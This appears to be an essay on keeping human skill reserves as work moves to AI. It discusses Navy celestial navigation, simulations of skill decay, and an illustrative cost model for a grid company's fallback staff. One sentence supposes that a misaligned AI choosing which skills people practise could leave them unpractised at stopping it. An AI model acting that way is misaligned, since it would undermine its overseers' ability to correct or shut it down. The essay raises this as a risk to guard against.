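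Even a skilled navigator with a sextant may be off by several miles, while GPS is accurate to within yards. An error of several miles is acceptable in mid-ocean but far too large for entering a harbour. A reserve of people can therefore be valuable even if they do the job much worse than the machine, as long as everyone knows which parts of the job they can still do.

The Navy also had advantages that a society might lack after long delegation. It had stopped for only five to ten years, so it presumably still employed people who had learned the method properly. It was also acting on a threat rather than responding to a disaster, so it could take several years to do the work.

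### Would one day a week be enough?

None of these systems was designed for people who delegate most of their thinking to AI. Park and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much practice such people would need. At each step, each of 100 simulated workers either does a task or gives it to an AI whose capability is 0.9 on a scale where 1 is full human competence. The table shows the workers' own final capability when a rule makes them do some tasks unaided.

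| Tasks the rule makes workers do unaided | Final human capability | Gain over no rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% |

Park and colleagues emphasise that requiring workers to practise 20% of the time, or one day a week, preserves 92% more capability than the paper's baseline. That figure is relative to the baseline, and the workers still end up with less than a third of full competence. Only requiring 40% takes them past half of full competence, which the paper treats as the threshold for resilience.

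In a related simulation, workers whose AI never fails end up with a skill level of 0.127, while those whose AI is unavailable in a quarter of the steps end up at 0.346, about 2.7 times as high. The outages help only because they force people to practise, so planned days without AI should help in much the same way and do less harm than surprise outages.

Both results depend on the strong assumptions that every unaided task is equally good practice and that new workers arrive with only the average skill of existing ones. The simulation also assumes that AI can do about 70% of the work, so people get a lot of practice on the rest even without a rule requiring it. If AI could do everything, then at the paper's standard rates of learning and forgetting, people who did 20% of the work themselves would settle at less than 1% of full competence, and those who did half would settle at only about 41%.

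Real pilots seem to do better than that. Park and colleagues say pilots fly by hand for 5 to 15 minutes a flight, yet those Casner and colleagues tested in 2014 could still control an aircraft well. A little regular practice is probably enough for some skills, particularly physical ones. The simulated benefit also depends on the settings. When the AI fails in a fifth of the steps, capability improves by anywhere from 1.2-fold to 11-fold.

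No field trial supports the 92% or the 2.7-fold figure. These figures are a reason to run one, but 20% would be an arbitrary number to write into a regulation. The paper also offers no data for its estimate that productivity would fall by about 20% on each day without AI, or 4% over a five-day week with one such day.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest a more flexible approach, in which a system for dividing work between people and AI would occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have given to AI, purely to maintain their skills. The system could also track what junior staff can do, give them tasks just beyond that level, and gradually withdraw the AI's help. This would address the risk that beginners never learn the job, which drills for veterans cannot do.

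The proposal is tentative, and Tomašev and colleagues do not test it or specify how many tasks people would need. Letting an AI system alone decide which skills people keep would also be unwise, because a misaligned system could give people plenty of practice at everything except the work they would need to stop it.

### The cost of a reserve for one grid company

A rough calculation with illustrative figures can show what determines the cost. Suppose a regional grid company wants to keep enough people in practice to run its network without AI. Running it that way takes 40 people on duty at all times, mostly at substations.

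| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People on duty in fallback operation | 10 in the control room and 30 at substations | Invented; FERC supports the need for extra staff but gives no number |
| Working week in a crisis | 42 hours, so four people cover each post round the clock | Invented |
| Reserve members who can come in | 80% | Invented |
| Skill lost in a year without practice | 30% | Invented |
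| Lowest acceptable skill | 90% of the level just after practice | Invented |
| Practice session | 8 hours, after which skill is fully restored | Invented, and probably optimistic |
| Instructors and simulators | Cost as much as the trainees' time | Invented |
| Workforce | 1,000 people, each paid for 2,000 hours a year at the same rate | Invented |

To fill 40 posts round the clock, the company needs 160 people. Since only 80% of the reserve can come in, it must keep 200 in practice:

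reserve = 40 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 200 people

If people lose 30% of their skill in a year, they keep 0.7 of it. The time they take to fall to 90% is:

time between sessions = ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.7 ≈ 0.3 years, or about three and a half months

Four sessions a year would be enough, which means 32 hours of practice per person. With the cost of instructors and simulators included:

yearly cost = (200 × 32 × 2) ÷ (1,000 × 2,000) = 0.64% of payroll

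This is much more practice than the two hours every two years that NERC requires for field staff. On the same assumptions, someone who practised only every two years would fall to 49% of full skill between sessions. Real field staff probably lose less, because they work on similar equipment every day.

The 0.64% is low because the company doesn't have to teach anyone the job from scratch. Once AI does all the ordinary work, nobody will learn the job by doing it, and the company will have to train replacements from scratch. If 10% of the reserve leave each year and each replacement needs 1,000 hours of training, with instructors and simulators again doubling the cost, training replacements adds another 2% of payroll, about three times the cost of keeping the reserve in practice.

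| Situation | Yearly cost as a share of payroll |
|---|---|
| New staff still learn the job through ordinary work | 0.64% |
| The company must train replacements specially | 2.6% |
| As above, but people lose 50% of their skill in a year | 3.1% |
| As in the second row, but fallback needs 80 people on duty | 5.3% |
| As in the second row, but the company has only 250 staff | 10.6% |

The cost depends much more on the size of the workforce than on how fast people forget. If AI lets the company cut its staff from 1,000 to 250, the same reserve takes up four times as large a share of payroll. If the company cuts its staff to 100, the reserve is twice the size of the workforce, so the company would have to pay another 100 people to stay available, perhaps as armies pay reservists. The reserve's share of payroll is therefore smallest before the company automates, when a reserve may seem least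 necessary, and grows as the company comes to depend on AI.

### Objections to keeping a reserve

A company that paid for a reserve might lose business to one that didn't. Governments can address this by applying the same rule to every company, as they do for grid operators and airlines. If no crisis came, the reserve would go unused, but it would still have provided protection, as a fire brigade does in a year without fires. Whether that protection is worth the cost depends on how likely people think a crisis is. A service that can run for months on stored supplies may not need a reserve at all.

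Practice can also harm the people a service is meant to help. If AI finds more tumours than doctors do, a patient whose scan goes to an unaided doctor gets worse care for the sake of the doctor's training. This is a serious objection to compulsory days without AI in hospitals. But doctors could read old scans with known outcomes, or commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings. Either would take time without giving the patient a worse result. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by how much harm a mistake would do and whether people could undo it, and the same criteria could identify live work that is safe to practise on. Simulators are better for higher-stakes tasks, because low-stakes work is poor preparation for them.

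Drills also tend to become a formality. The Coast Guard requires its largest classes of ship to stay proficient in celestial navigation, yet according to a U.S. Naval Institute article, most sextants get more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers. Regulators have advised grid companies to go beyond "paper drills and tabletop exercises" (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC NERC Issue Joint Report Identifying Beneficial Practices for Grid Restoration*, 2016), but that isn't always practical. Recommendations from a blackstart study published by WECC (2025), which oversees grid reliability in the western United States and Canada, accept tabletop exercises where companies cannot test generators in winter, but also call for better simulator training for extreme cold.

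The best reply is to measure performance rather than attendance. An inspector could arrive without warning, have the AI switched off for a shift, and measure how much of the service people can maintain. This would also let the country measure the share of need that fallback operation can meet, rather than guess it. Failing the test must also have consequences. A pilot who fails a check has to retrain before flying passengers again, but a watch officer who never uses the sextant may face no consequences until the GPS fails.

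Deciding which skills to keep is harder. The Navy dropped celestial navigation because GPS was better, then changed its mind when it became more worried about cyberattacks. A country could make the same mistake with hundreds of jobs, or spend money preserving manual procedures for equipment that no longer exists. People who practise an old skill also have less time to learn a new one. In a two-skill version of Park and colleagues' model, moving the time saved on one skill to the other slightly raised total capability, but only while AI could not do the second job as well.

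A country can choose reasonably which skills to keep ready without predicting every crisis. It could keep full reserves of trained workers for stopping AI systems and for essential services whose supplies would run out before anyone could relearn the work. For most other jobs, it might need only a few people who can still do the work and teach it, since a shortage of instructors can delay retraining for years. Inspectors would have to review these choices whenever a service installed new equipment or delegated more of its work, because workers trained on the old controls may be unable to use the new ones.
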